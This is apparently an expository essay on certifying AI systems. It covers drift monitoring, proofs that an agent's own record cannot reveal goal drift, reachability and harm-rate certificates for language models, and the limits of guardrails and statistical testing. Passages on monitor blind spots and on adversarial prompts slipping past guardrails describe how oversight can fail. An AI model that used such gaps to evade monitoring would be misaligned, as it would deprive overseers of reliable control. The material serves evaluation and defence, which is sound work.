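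Suppose the team replaces the program that measures distance on day 9, and the new one gives readings half as large. The model has not changed, but the reading falls from 13 to 6.5 and S falls from 6 to 1.5. The alarm stops, and the team may conclude that the model has recovered.

*Cybersecurity Under Change* (2026) addresses this problem in security monitoring, where teams keep replacing their scanners, log formats and severity scores. A claim that risk is falling depends on how risk is measured, so readings from before and after an update are comparable only if the method stays fixed. The paper proposes freezing a written record of the system's boundary, the definition of a defect, the measuring scale, the method of observation, and the changes that count as neutral.

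If the scale has to change, the team needs a proven conversion between the old scale and the new one. If tests show that the new program's readings are always between 0.4 and 0.6 times the old ones, a new reading of 6.5 corresponds to an old reading between 10.8 and 16.3. That range is too wide to show whether the drift has stopped, but it rules out a return to the normal average of 10.

The baseline must also stay fixed. If the team reset m every week to the previous week's average, a slow drift might never raise an alarm. A limit on the size of each upgrade has the same weakness, because ten upgrades that each move the model by 1 can move it by 10 in total. *Cybersecurity Under Change* therefore requires the total effect of all upgrades to be finite. If the first upgrade moves the model by 1 and each later one moves it at most half as far as the one before, the total never exceeds 2. A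 developer who wants to keep improving a product may find this difficult to promise.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. A team can use last year's frauds to check whether a fraud model has changed, but not whether it catches this year's frauds. The team therefore also needs new tests, and needs to keep their results separate from the old series. Low drift may not always be desirable, since a model sometimes needs to change.

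### What a system's own record cannot show

All of these methods depend on data that a monitor can read, but some kinds of drift leave no trace in that data. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proves this for goal drift, in which a system starts to pursue something other than the goal its owner authorised. The paper defines a system's record as everything the system can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs.

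Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. In one run, the alias leads to service A. In another, someone has redirected it to service B, which gives the same responses. The records of the two runs are identical, but in the second the agent has updated the wrong service. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

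The proof is short and applies to any system, however capable, but it does not show that every record is inadequate. Li and colleagues stress that someone has to establish, for each deployment, that two such runs could occur. If the agent received authenticated proof of the service's identity, the two records would differ and the problem would disappear. In general, a correct verdict is possible exactly when no two runs with the same information require different verdicts. An auditor can therefore test the available evidence by looking for two runs that would produce the same evidence but require different verdicts.

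According to a second theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof is the same as the earlier one for Rice's theorem, except that the system switches goals instead of opening a valve. Like Rice's theorem, this result does not rule out proofs about particular systems. It also does not rule out checks over limited periods, since simulation can check any fixed number of steps for the deterministic systems in the theorem.

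Some narrower guarantees are still possible. A monitor such as CUSUM can detect, with a measured error rate, that a record differs from a known baseline. An auditor can estimate and bound how often the agent goes wrong by checking a random sample of runs against outside evidence, such as the true identity of the service. The audit requires reliable labels and a sample that represents the runs the claim is meant to cover.

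Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. Suppose each step of a task has at least a 0.95 probability of being correct if all the earlier steps were correct. Then the probability that 13 steps in a row are correct is at least 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and with a 14th step the guarantee drops below one half. If a check after every 13 steps corrects at least 99% of the errors that reach it and never spoils correct work, the chance that any check in a 100-step task leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. The 0.95 and 99% are illustrative. Real values have to come from comparisons with outside evidence, and any update to a model that keeps learning can change them.

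## Can a language model or an AI agent be certified in this way?

Unlike a drone, a language model has no short list of physical quantities that describes its condition. None of its billions of internal numbers directly measures what users care about, such as whether a reply is safe. Researchers have nevertheless certified some claims about language models, most of them about how often something happens on a chosen set of prompts. A few are proofs about the model's inner workings, but these establish little about its behaviour.

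### Four loops, one inside another

In November 2026, Amo Alonso and Pavone described a generative model in control engineering terms, as four dynamical systems, each running inside the next. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight to Boston. The model splits the request into tokens and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Within a layer, information passes from token to token. Successive layers refine the vectors, and the last layer's output determines the next token of the reply. The model adds that token to the text and runs all the layers again. When the reply is complete, the user answers, and the process repeats on the longer conversation.

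| Axis | State | Result with a guarantee | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The vector at each position | Old tokens' influence stays bounded if every step shrinks it | Better recall in designs that can ignore irrelevant tokens |
| Layers | All the vectors after a given layer | Skip connections limit how fast the vectors become alike | Steering made a model's text less negative |
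| Generation steps | The text written so far | None | A decoder based on optimal control made about a tenth of the error of two ordinary ones |
| Exchanges with the world | The whole context, including the results of actions | A sampled estimate of which outputs prompts can reach | More outputs reachable when the prompt includes examples |

On the token axis, the guarantee is stability in the literal sense, as in the rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t). But if a token keeps only 90% of its influence at each position, about 0.003% remains after 100 positions, so the token then has almost no effect on the model. Attention, the mechanism in most of today's language models, avoids this because it behaves more like the rule x(t+1) = x(t), under which influence does not fade.

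The guarantee for layers concerns skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without them, the token vectors become more alike at every layer until the model can't tell them apart. Let μ measure how far the vectors are from their average, let s be the strength of the skip connection (1 in an ordinary model), and let c be a bound on the effect of the layer's own computation. The theorem requires

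s²/2 > a(c + |s|)²

and guarantees that μ² after L layers is at least a^L times its starting value. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that a strong skip connection can make the collapse as slow as anyone likes, because a can approach 1. Their condition does not allow this. Since c cannot be negative, (c + |s|)² is at least s², so a must be below 1/2. In a model with 32 layers, the guarantee would still let μ shrink by a factor of 65,000. The measurements are more reassuring, since the vectors of two trained models collapsed only when s was close to zero. In any case, a model whose token vectors stay perfectly distinct can still give dangerous advice.

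Steering comes closer to certifying a model's behaviour. Researchers fit a formula that measures a feature, such as negativity, from the vectors inside a layer, and choose a permitted range for the reading. When the reading leaves that range, a controller makes the smallest correction that brings it back. For example, suppose the reading is 2h, where h is a single internal number, and the limit is 0.5. If h is 0.4, the reading is 0.8, so the controller subtracts 0.15 from h, which guarantees a new reading of 0.5. But the formula was fitted to a limited set of examples and may not measure negativity in other text, so researchers still have to measure the effect on the text the model produces.

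Engineers have designed each of these controllers separately. A correction in one loop changes the conditions in the loops inside it, so guarantees that hold for each loop alone may fail when the loops are combined. Amo Alonso and Pavone leave the combined controller to future work.

### Which outputs can prompts reach?

For the outermost loop, Amo Alonso and Pavone present a certificate of reachability from *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026). An output is reachable if some sequence of prompts leads the model to it. Stability, by contrast, is about whether a system returns after a push. A regulator might care about reachability because an operator should always be able to get an agent to stop, and no user should be able to get instructions for a weapon.

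The tester divides the possible measurements of the output into Q cells, for example 100 bands of a toxicity score. Each rollout is a complete conversation with randomly chosen prompts, and the tester notes which cell the final output falls into. The required number of rollouts is

J ≥ max(Q, log(δ/Q) / log(1 − ε))

Here ε is the smallest probability the tester cares about, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong result. If a cell comes up with probability at least ε, then J independent rollouts all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^J. With Q such cells, the chance of missing at least one is at most Q(1 − ε)^J. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for J gives the second term. For Q = 100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the term is 148.2, so the tester needs 149 rollouts.

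The tester can then be 95% confident of having seen every cell that comes up in at least 5% of rollouts. The calculation needs no access to the model's weights and works for a model of any size. It also seems to overestimate the number of rollouts needed. In a check on a real model with 10 cells, the formula gave 104 rollouts, but about 40 were enough.

Cheng and colleagues discard outputs rarer than ε as negligible, which is a weakness when the outputs that matter are rare ones, such as instructions for building a weapon. An output that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 22% chance of never appearing in 149 of them, and one that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts has a more than 98% chance. Lowering ε to one in 10,000 raises the number of rollouts required to about 76,000.

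The number of rollouts required is easy to underestimate. For an example with 8 cells, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, Cheng and colleagues give 2,204 rollouts, but the formula gives 5,073. Mixing base-10 and natural logarithms gives the lower figure. With 2,204 rollouts, the bound on the chance of missing a cell would be 88% instead of 5%.

### Gemma3-4B and the formality test

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three small language models, including Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma3-4B. Each conversation started from an opening line that another model had written. The user then asked for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the reply. If the score didn't match the request, the next message gave the requested and actual scores and asked the model to try again, for up to five turns. The researchers allowed an error of 0.1 and called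 a score controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of the openings.

Amo Alonso and Pavone found that after five turns, the controllable scores for Gemma3-4B covered "barely half the output range". When the first message also contained five sample texts with their scores, they covered the whole range. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the prompt. A certificate for this model would therefore have to specify the form of the prompts as well as the model.

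Good results on one task also did not carry over to others. Even with examples, Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable when the user asked for an odd or an even number. Larger models may do better. Across Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, control over formality improved with size. But without examples, even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

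A conversation can also reach a score without settling on it. Cheng and colleagues expected the replies to converge on the requested formality, but the replies often overshot it. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%. The first four replies scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth was identical to the second. The loop had settled around the wrong value, but the test would count this as a success because the error was well under 0.1.

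### Does the certificate hold for any prompts?

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that a regulator could adopt this kind of certificate now, without waiting for the harder problems to be solved. They say that developers can overfit or game a benchmark, whereas a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". That last claim is fair for the skip-connection theorem if its constants hold for every input, but it is wrong for the reachability certificate. They define an output as robustly reachable if the model can reach it from a large enough share of starting contexts, and the tester chooses the distribution of those contexts.

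The choice of test openings can decide whether a system passes. Suppose users of a council's chatbot can get it to hand them over to a human from 95% of English opening messages but only 60% of Welsh ones. If 2% of the test openings are in Welsh, the overall share is 94.3%, which passes a 90% threshold. If half of the opening messages residents send are in Welsh, the share for those messages is 77.5%, which fails.

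The confusion may come from the term "distribution-free", which means that the formula works for any distribution the tester picks. The result still applies only to that distribution. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation: "Guarantees do not transfer to new choices of these variables." The variables are the distribution of prompts, the distribution of openings, and the way of measuring the output.

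A regulator could still use the certificate by recording the distribution as part of the operating domain. That would work reasonably well for ordinary customers, whose messages a company can sample, but badly for attackers, who search for the rare opening that succeeds.

### Why agents are the hardest case

Amo Alonso and Pavone consider exchanges with the world the hardest of the four axes to control. An engineer with access to the model can read and change every vector inside it, but a controller working from outside can only send another message and read the reply. For an agent, the rest of the loop consists of websites, databases, other programs and people, and nobody has equations for these. The proofs about drones could add an error term to allow for the gap between the equations and the machine, but that method can't be applied to an agent's surroundings without equations for them.

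Sampling removes the need for equations, but it requires many independent runs from comparable starting conditions. A tester can easily restart a chat 149 times. An agent that has sent an invoice or deleted a file has changed its surroundings, so the tester needs a simulated copy that can be reset. The certificate then applies to the copy, and someone has to show that the real environment behaves the same way.

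The property to be certified is also rarely numerical. A neural network can score formality, if imperfectly, but no comparable score exists for whether an agent stayed within what its owner authorised. The agent's own record may not even contain enough information to tell, as Li and colleagues proved for goal drift.

Amo Alonso and Pavone want control at this level to be the last line of defence, backed by controls on the other three axes. A supervisor can respond to an action only after the model has finished computing it.

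### Certificates for harmful output

Other researchers have given up describing the model as a dynamical system and instead put bounds on how often it fails. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that such bounds are the strongest guarantee available for real deployments, because verifiers that analyse the weights do not scale to deployed models and the weights of many leading models are secret.

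Lumos is a programming language for writing the specification. The tester describes a family of prompts as a graph, and the program draws prompts from it at random and calculates bounds on the failure rate. In a test of conversations, for example, each point on the graph is a harmful question, and links join questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation that repeatedly raises a dangerous subject in different ways. Because the distribution is written as a program, an auditor can read it, dispute it and run it again. Chaudhary and colleagues also mention an earlier certificate for agents, which covers whether they select the correct tool.

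The main results are certificates of failure. With high confidence, Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, responded safely at most 10% of the time to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. With 95% confidence, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts. A regulator could reasonably refuse approval based on either result.

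Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The bound has no statistical error, but it covers only one prompt at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful reply consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model will write it with probability 0.001. The probability of harm is at least the total probability of the different harmful replies found so far. The search for these replies uses the model's internal vectors to guess which ones are likely to turn harmful, and a bad guess wastes computing time but cannot make the bound false.

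In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which showed only that the probability of one was below about 5%. With the same budget and settings, the search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million.

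A lower bound like this can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful output, but not that the model is safe. The bound also depends on how harm is defined, and a list of three words is a crude definition. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

To approve a model, a regulator would need an upper bound on its risk. *C-SafeGen* (2026) provides one that holds with high probability for a given model configuration, under assumptions it calls mild. It also introduces a text-generation method in which a separate guardrail model steers the choice of tokens to keep the risk within a certified limit. How well this protects users depends on how well the guardrail model recognises unsafe text.

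### Can any set of guardrails stop every prompt?

Guardrails are the rules and filters that developers put around a model to block forbidden requests. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev is a scientist, presented it as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring.

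The main theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A fixed policy blocks some prompts, and a checker accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. The set of blocked prompts is infinite because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.

Vassilev then adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is more than n bits long". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If the checker could confirm it for one of them, a program could search through all possible proofs, find the first prompt with a valid one, and output that prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus enough space to write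 down n, which takes only about 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement proved about the prompt it outputs. So when n is large, the checker cannot confirm the statement for any x, even where it is true.

A second version of the theorem covers real systems, whose prompts must fit into a finite context window. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but Vassilev notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test them all.

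Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs that output x, not whether x is harmful. By definition, x is also a prompt that the policy blocks. The theorem even applies to a guardrail that rejects every prompt, which is a single finite rule that nothing gets past. To show that a useful system can't be robust, the proof would need a further assumption about what the system must allow.

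Other evidence supports the conclusion better. By Rice's theorem, no filter can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, so a coding agent that may run any program cannot have a perfect filter. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a related result for gatekeepers of AI agents in its title. Failing to approve a safe program is less dangerous than approving an unsafe one, since it harms nobody directly. Vassilev also cites a large public competition, reported in 2025, in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

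*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and argues that even practical, limited certification schemes cannot rule out every form of evasion. It considers an AI with unbounded capacity to learn. For systems with finite hardware, it relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. But the theorem covers structures of all sizes at once, so it does not rule out checking one particular machine, which is possible in principle but usually far too slow.

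These results do not rule out a certificate for a narrow domain. If users can only choose one option from each of three 20-option menus, there are 8,000 possible inputs. A tester can try them all, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Developers can also limit an agent's actions instead of its prompts. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a separate, ordinary program that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £100. Engineers can prove that the program enforces this limit whatever anyone says to the agent, although the agent could still pay £90 to a fraudster.

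For open-ended use, Vassilev recommends that teams search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

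## What can statistical testing certify where proof does not reach?

A regulator might accept good evidence that a model fails rarely enough, even if nobody can prove that it never fails. In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed passing a model if a tester's upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate, which an authority fixes in advance for a stated operating domain. The tester needs no access to the model's weights.

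Levy and Perl compare the acceptable rate to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents society has implicitly accepted and does not make every driver safe. Once the authority has published the rate and the domain, anyone can repeat the test to confirm or refute the certificate, which is not possible with a developer's description of its own safety procedures. Whether the test can produce a valid bound is a harder question.

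### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The test uses two tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the first, whose name stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It estimates how often random changes to one input would make a classifier give a wrong answer. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Make many randomly altered copies, for example 10,000, in which no colour value changes by more than a set amount.
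2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Use a statistical test, Anderson–Darling, to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a formula called the Box–Cox transformation and test again. If they still do not fit, RoMA gives no result.
4. Fit a bell curve to the scores and read off the share that would exceed a threshold, above which a wrong answer counts as a failure.

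In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the photograph's robustness score was about 96%. The rescaling step matters because, without it, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate to a whole category, such as all pictures of ships. It runs RoMA on a sample of images, averages their scores, and limits the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too high by t or more is at most

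exp(−2nt²)

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) used 100 images per category and allowed an error of 5 percentage points. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and the reported chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category. But for n = 100 and t = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives 61%. The paper got the lower figure by assuming that every score lies within five standard deviations of the average. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, so the result depends on another assumption about bell curves. Without it, 99% confidence would require 922 images per category.

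The scores also leave out images that the model gets wrong before anyone alters them. This classifier mislabelled 6.3% of ordinary test images, so a regulator who read "99.91%" as the chance of a correct answer would overestimate its accuracy.

### Checking RoMA against exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into safe and unsafe pieces and adds up their sizes. On six small networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point of the exact answer. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour, and was faster on two of the six.

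On five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA finished in under 16 minutes, while Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours. Without exact answers to compare against, we can't tell how accurate RoMA was on these networks.

The six small networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. An error of 1 percentage point is small relative to those rates, but it is ten million times 10⁻⁹, the rate Levy and Perl take from aviation. The comparison therefore supports RoMA only as a way of measuring common failures, although Levy and Perl say it confirms that RoMA can provide the assurance that mission-critical uses demand.

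The results for language were mixed. The researchers tested two versions of a 110-million-parameter model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they added typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. RoMA's estimate for the better version was still close, at 94.44% against an exact 94.61%, but Levy and Perl accept that it could not support a certificate. They suggest switching to a similar type of change for which the scores are normally distributed, such as word replacements, but the resulting certificate would not cover the typing errors that users make.

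Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. They set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe the steps but report no measurements, so no braking system has received a certificate.

### How many trials does 10⁻⁹ take?

As with the rollouts in the reachability certificate, a system that fails with probability p on each independent trial passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁹, a tester needs ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, trials without a failure. If the system failed once, the tester would have to start a longer test.

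Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. Setting exp(−2nt²) to 0.01 and t to 10⁻⁹ gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, 500 million times as many.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality | Time for the failure-free trials, at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 | 19 days |
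| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 23 billion | 53 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 525,000 years |

The times are for one machine. If each trial is a single image, the test could be much quicker. A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second would finish 4.6 billion in about five days. But the tester would need 4.6 billion independent, representative road scenes with known correct answers, and altering the same hundred photographs would not provide them.

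RoMA needs far fewer trials because it assumes the shape of the tail. On a bell curve, one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 samples is usually only about 3.2 standard deviations above it, so the samples contain no direct evidence about values as high as six. A normality test can show that the collected scores fit a bell curve, but not that higher scores would fit it too.

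Suppose one alteration in 100,000 confuses a model completely, while the scores for the rest follow a bell curve with a 10⁻⁹ probability of falling beyond the threshold. A sample of 10,000 altered copies has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad alterations. RoMA would then report a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

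Even if the curve has exactly the right shape, its width has to be estimated. With 200 samples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 5%. If it is 5% too low, the true failure rate is about six times the reported 10⁻⁹.

A failure rate per altered image is also different from a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each has a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a failure, the hourly rate could be as high as 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and a million cars that each drive for an hour a day could have 36 failures a day. The conversion depends on how errors cluster, since neighbouring frames tend to fail together and one missed frame need not cause a crash. It also depends on how often alterations like the tester's artificial ones occur on the road.

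### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies to it

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), makes the classic case against measuring such low failure rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, running 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

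Butler and Finelli also tested the common shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing the first few bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to below 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight controllers or braking systems, which receive several inputs a second.

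One reply is to count evidence from before testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a partial belief about the failure rate and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program will never fail. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability is on a failure rate just above 10⁻⁹, where tests are least likely to reveal it. Raising the assessor's confidence to 99% then requires 2.4 billion failure-free trials.

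That is still far too many, although the method helps more with milder targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it could make road testing feasible for vehicles that assessors already have good reason to trust. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driving software relies on imperfect machine learning and can't be expected to be free of faults, which would make a 90% belief in its perfection hard to defend.

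Redundancy is another reply. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that programmers make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder for everyone. Neural networks trained on similar data probably share weaknesses too. Showing that they rarely fail together takes as much testing as before.

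Littlewood's alternative is to back up a complex system with one simple enough to prove correct. If tests show that the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and there is at most a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw, then

P(both fail) ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

The calculation assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The main system needs to handle only about 46,000 demands without failure for 99% confidence. The same reasoning supports using the runtime monitors and verified backups that engineers already put around neural controllers.

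Proof can also reduce the testing needed within one program. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) prove what they can and sample only the rest. If a proof covers everything except a region that receives one input in 1,000, the 4.6 billion trials fall to 4.6 million, all inside that region. Their tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 short benchmark programs. The method suits ordinary code with simple branches, but it would be much harder to prove most of a large neural network's input space safe.

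The remaining option is to accept a less extreme target. Littlewood reports that experts judged the evidence for the reactor-protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, too weak for the original target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They accepted 10⁻³, which proved sufficient after a review of the plant's wider safety case.

AI evaluations can also meet modest targets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to these prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful replies to similar prompts is below 0.57%. Across eight test suites, Kaur found enough prompts for common harms but several orders of magnitude too few for rare, catastrophic ones.

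Better tests can partly make up for small samples. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. For deciding whether a model's harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a single failure of this attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful reply. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

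### Randomised smoothing

RoMA assumes that alterations are random, so it offers no protection against someone who searches for the one that works. Randomised smoothing does, within a limited distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability at least p_A and every other answer has probability at most p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

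R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If 44 noisy copies all get the same answer, a tester can be 99% confident that p_A is at least 0.9.

The bell curve is not a problem here because the tester creates the noise and knows its distribution. The method requires no assumption about the model's scores and no estimate of a one-in-a-billion tail.

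Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of the test images, the smoothed classifier was correct and provably stayed correct under any change smaller than R = 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. A change of size 0.5 can alter one value by about half its range. Spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by a third of a step on a scale from 0 to 255.

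The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original, so a product has to run the model many times for every answer. It also covers one input at a time and shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Rotating a photograph or adding rain usually changes the image by far more than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

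### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl suggest conformal prediction as a possible way to avoid RoMA's assumption of normality. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The model returns a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right one:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

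X is the new input, Y the correct answer, C(X) the set, and α the permitted error rate. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage from a model that reads scans. It takes 99 scans with known diagnoses, gives the model a score on each that is higher for worse predictions, and finds the 90th-lowest score. For a new scan, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than this threshold.

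This works because the correct diagnosis for the new scan is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The model can be of any kind or quality, but a poor one will produce sets too large to be useful. The one essential assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the old and new scans were equally likely to arrive in any order.

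The 90% is an average over all patients. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of them and 45% for the rest, the guarantee still holds. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for every kind of input is to return every possible answer.

The same limit applies to rare failures. To guarantee an error rate of 10⁻⁹, the hospital would need almost a billion diagnosed scans. With fewer, the required rank is greater than the number of known scores, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

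### When the inputs change

Like the pass rate of the council's chatbot, a failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a braking system misses a pedestrian in one in a million clear scenes and one in 1,000 snowy scenes. In a place where 1% of scenes are snowy, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Where 20% are snowy, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 18 times as high. A proof that covered every clear and snowy scene would hold in both places, because it does not depend on how common each kind is.

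If testers measure the failure rate under each condition separately, an authority can recalculate the overall rate for a new mixture of conditions. Levy and Perl's weights for glare, scratches and noise allow this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes versions of conformal prediction that handle certain changes in the inputs. These corrections require knowing how the mixture has changed, and they cannot provide a failure rate for a condition that nobody tested.

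Very low bounds on failure probability are especially sensitive to untested inputs. If one input in a million comes from an untested source, and the model could fail on all of them, the guaranteed bound rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. An operator would have to watch millions of inputs to notice such a small change. Drift detection can warn of larger changes, but the old certificate remains void until someone tests the model on the new inputs. Levy and Perl want a runtime monitor to trigger a fallback when conditions leave the certified domain. They also require a new test after any material update to the model.

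Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate. An attacker who finds the one prompt in a billion that makes a chatbot reveal private data can send it every time.

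## Would a certified AI system be safe?

A Lyapunov proof shows that a system returns to its reference state, but not that the state is a good one. If the people who validated the system overlooked a fault in that state, the certified system will keep returning to the fault.

### A stably biased lending model

AI decisions can systematically disadvantage some groups even when developers do not intend it, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose a bank validates a model that approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, although both groups are equally likely to repay. The gap, g, is 20 percentage points. Nobody checked it, so it became part of the accepted state. The bank retrains the model every month, and a control program removes a tenth of any departure from the validated gap:

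g(t+1) − 20 = 0.9(g(t) − 20)

The function V = (g − 20)² falls by 19% a month from any starting gap, so the bank can prove that the model is asymptotically stable.

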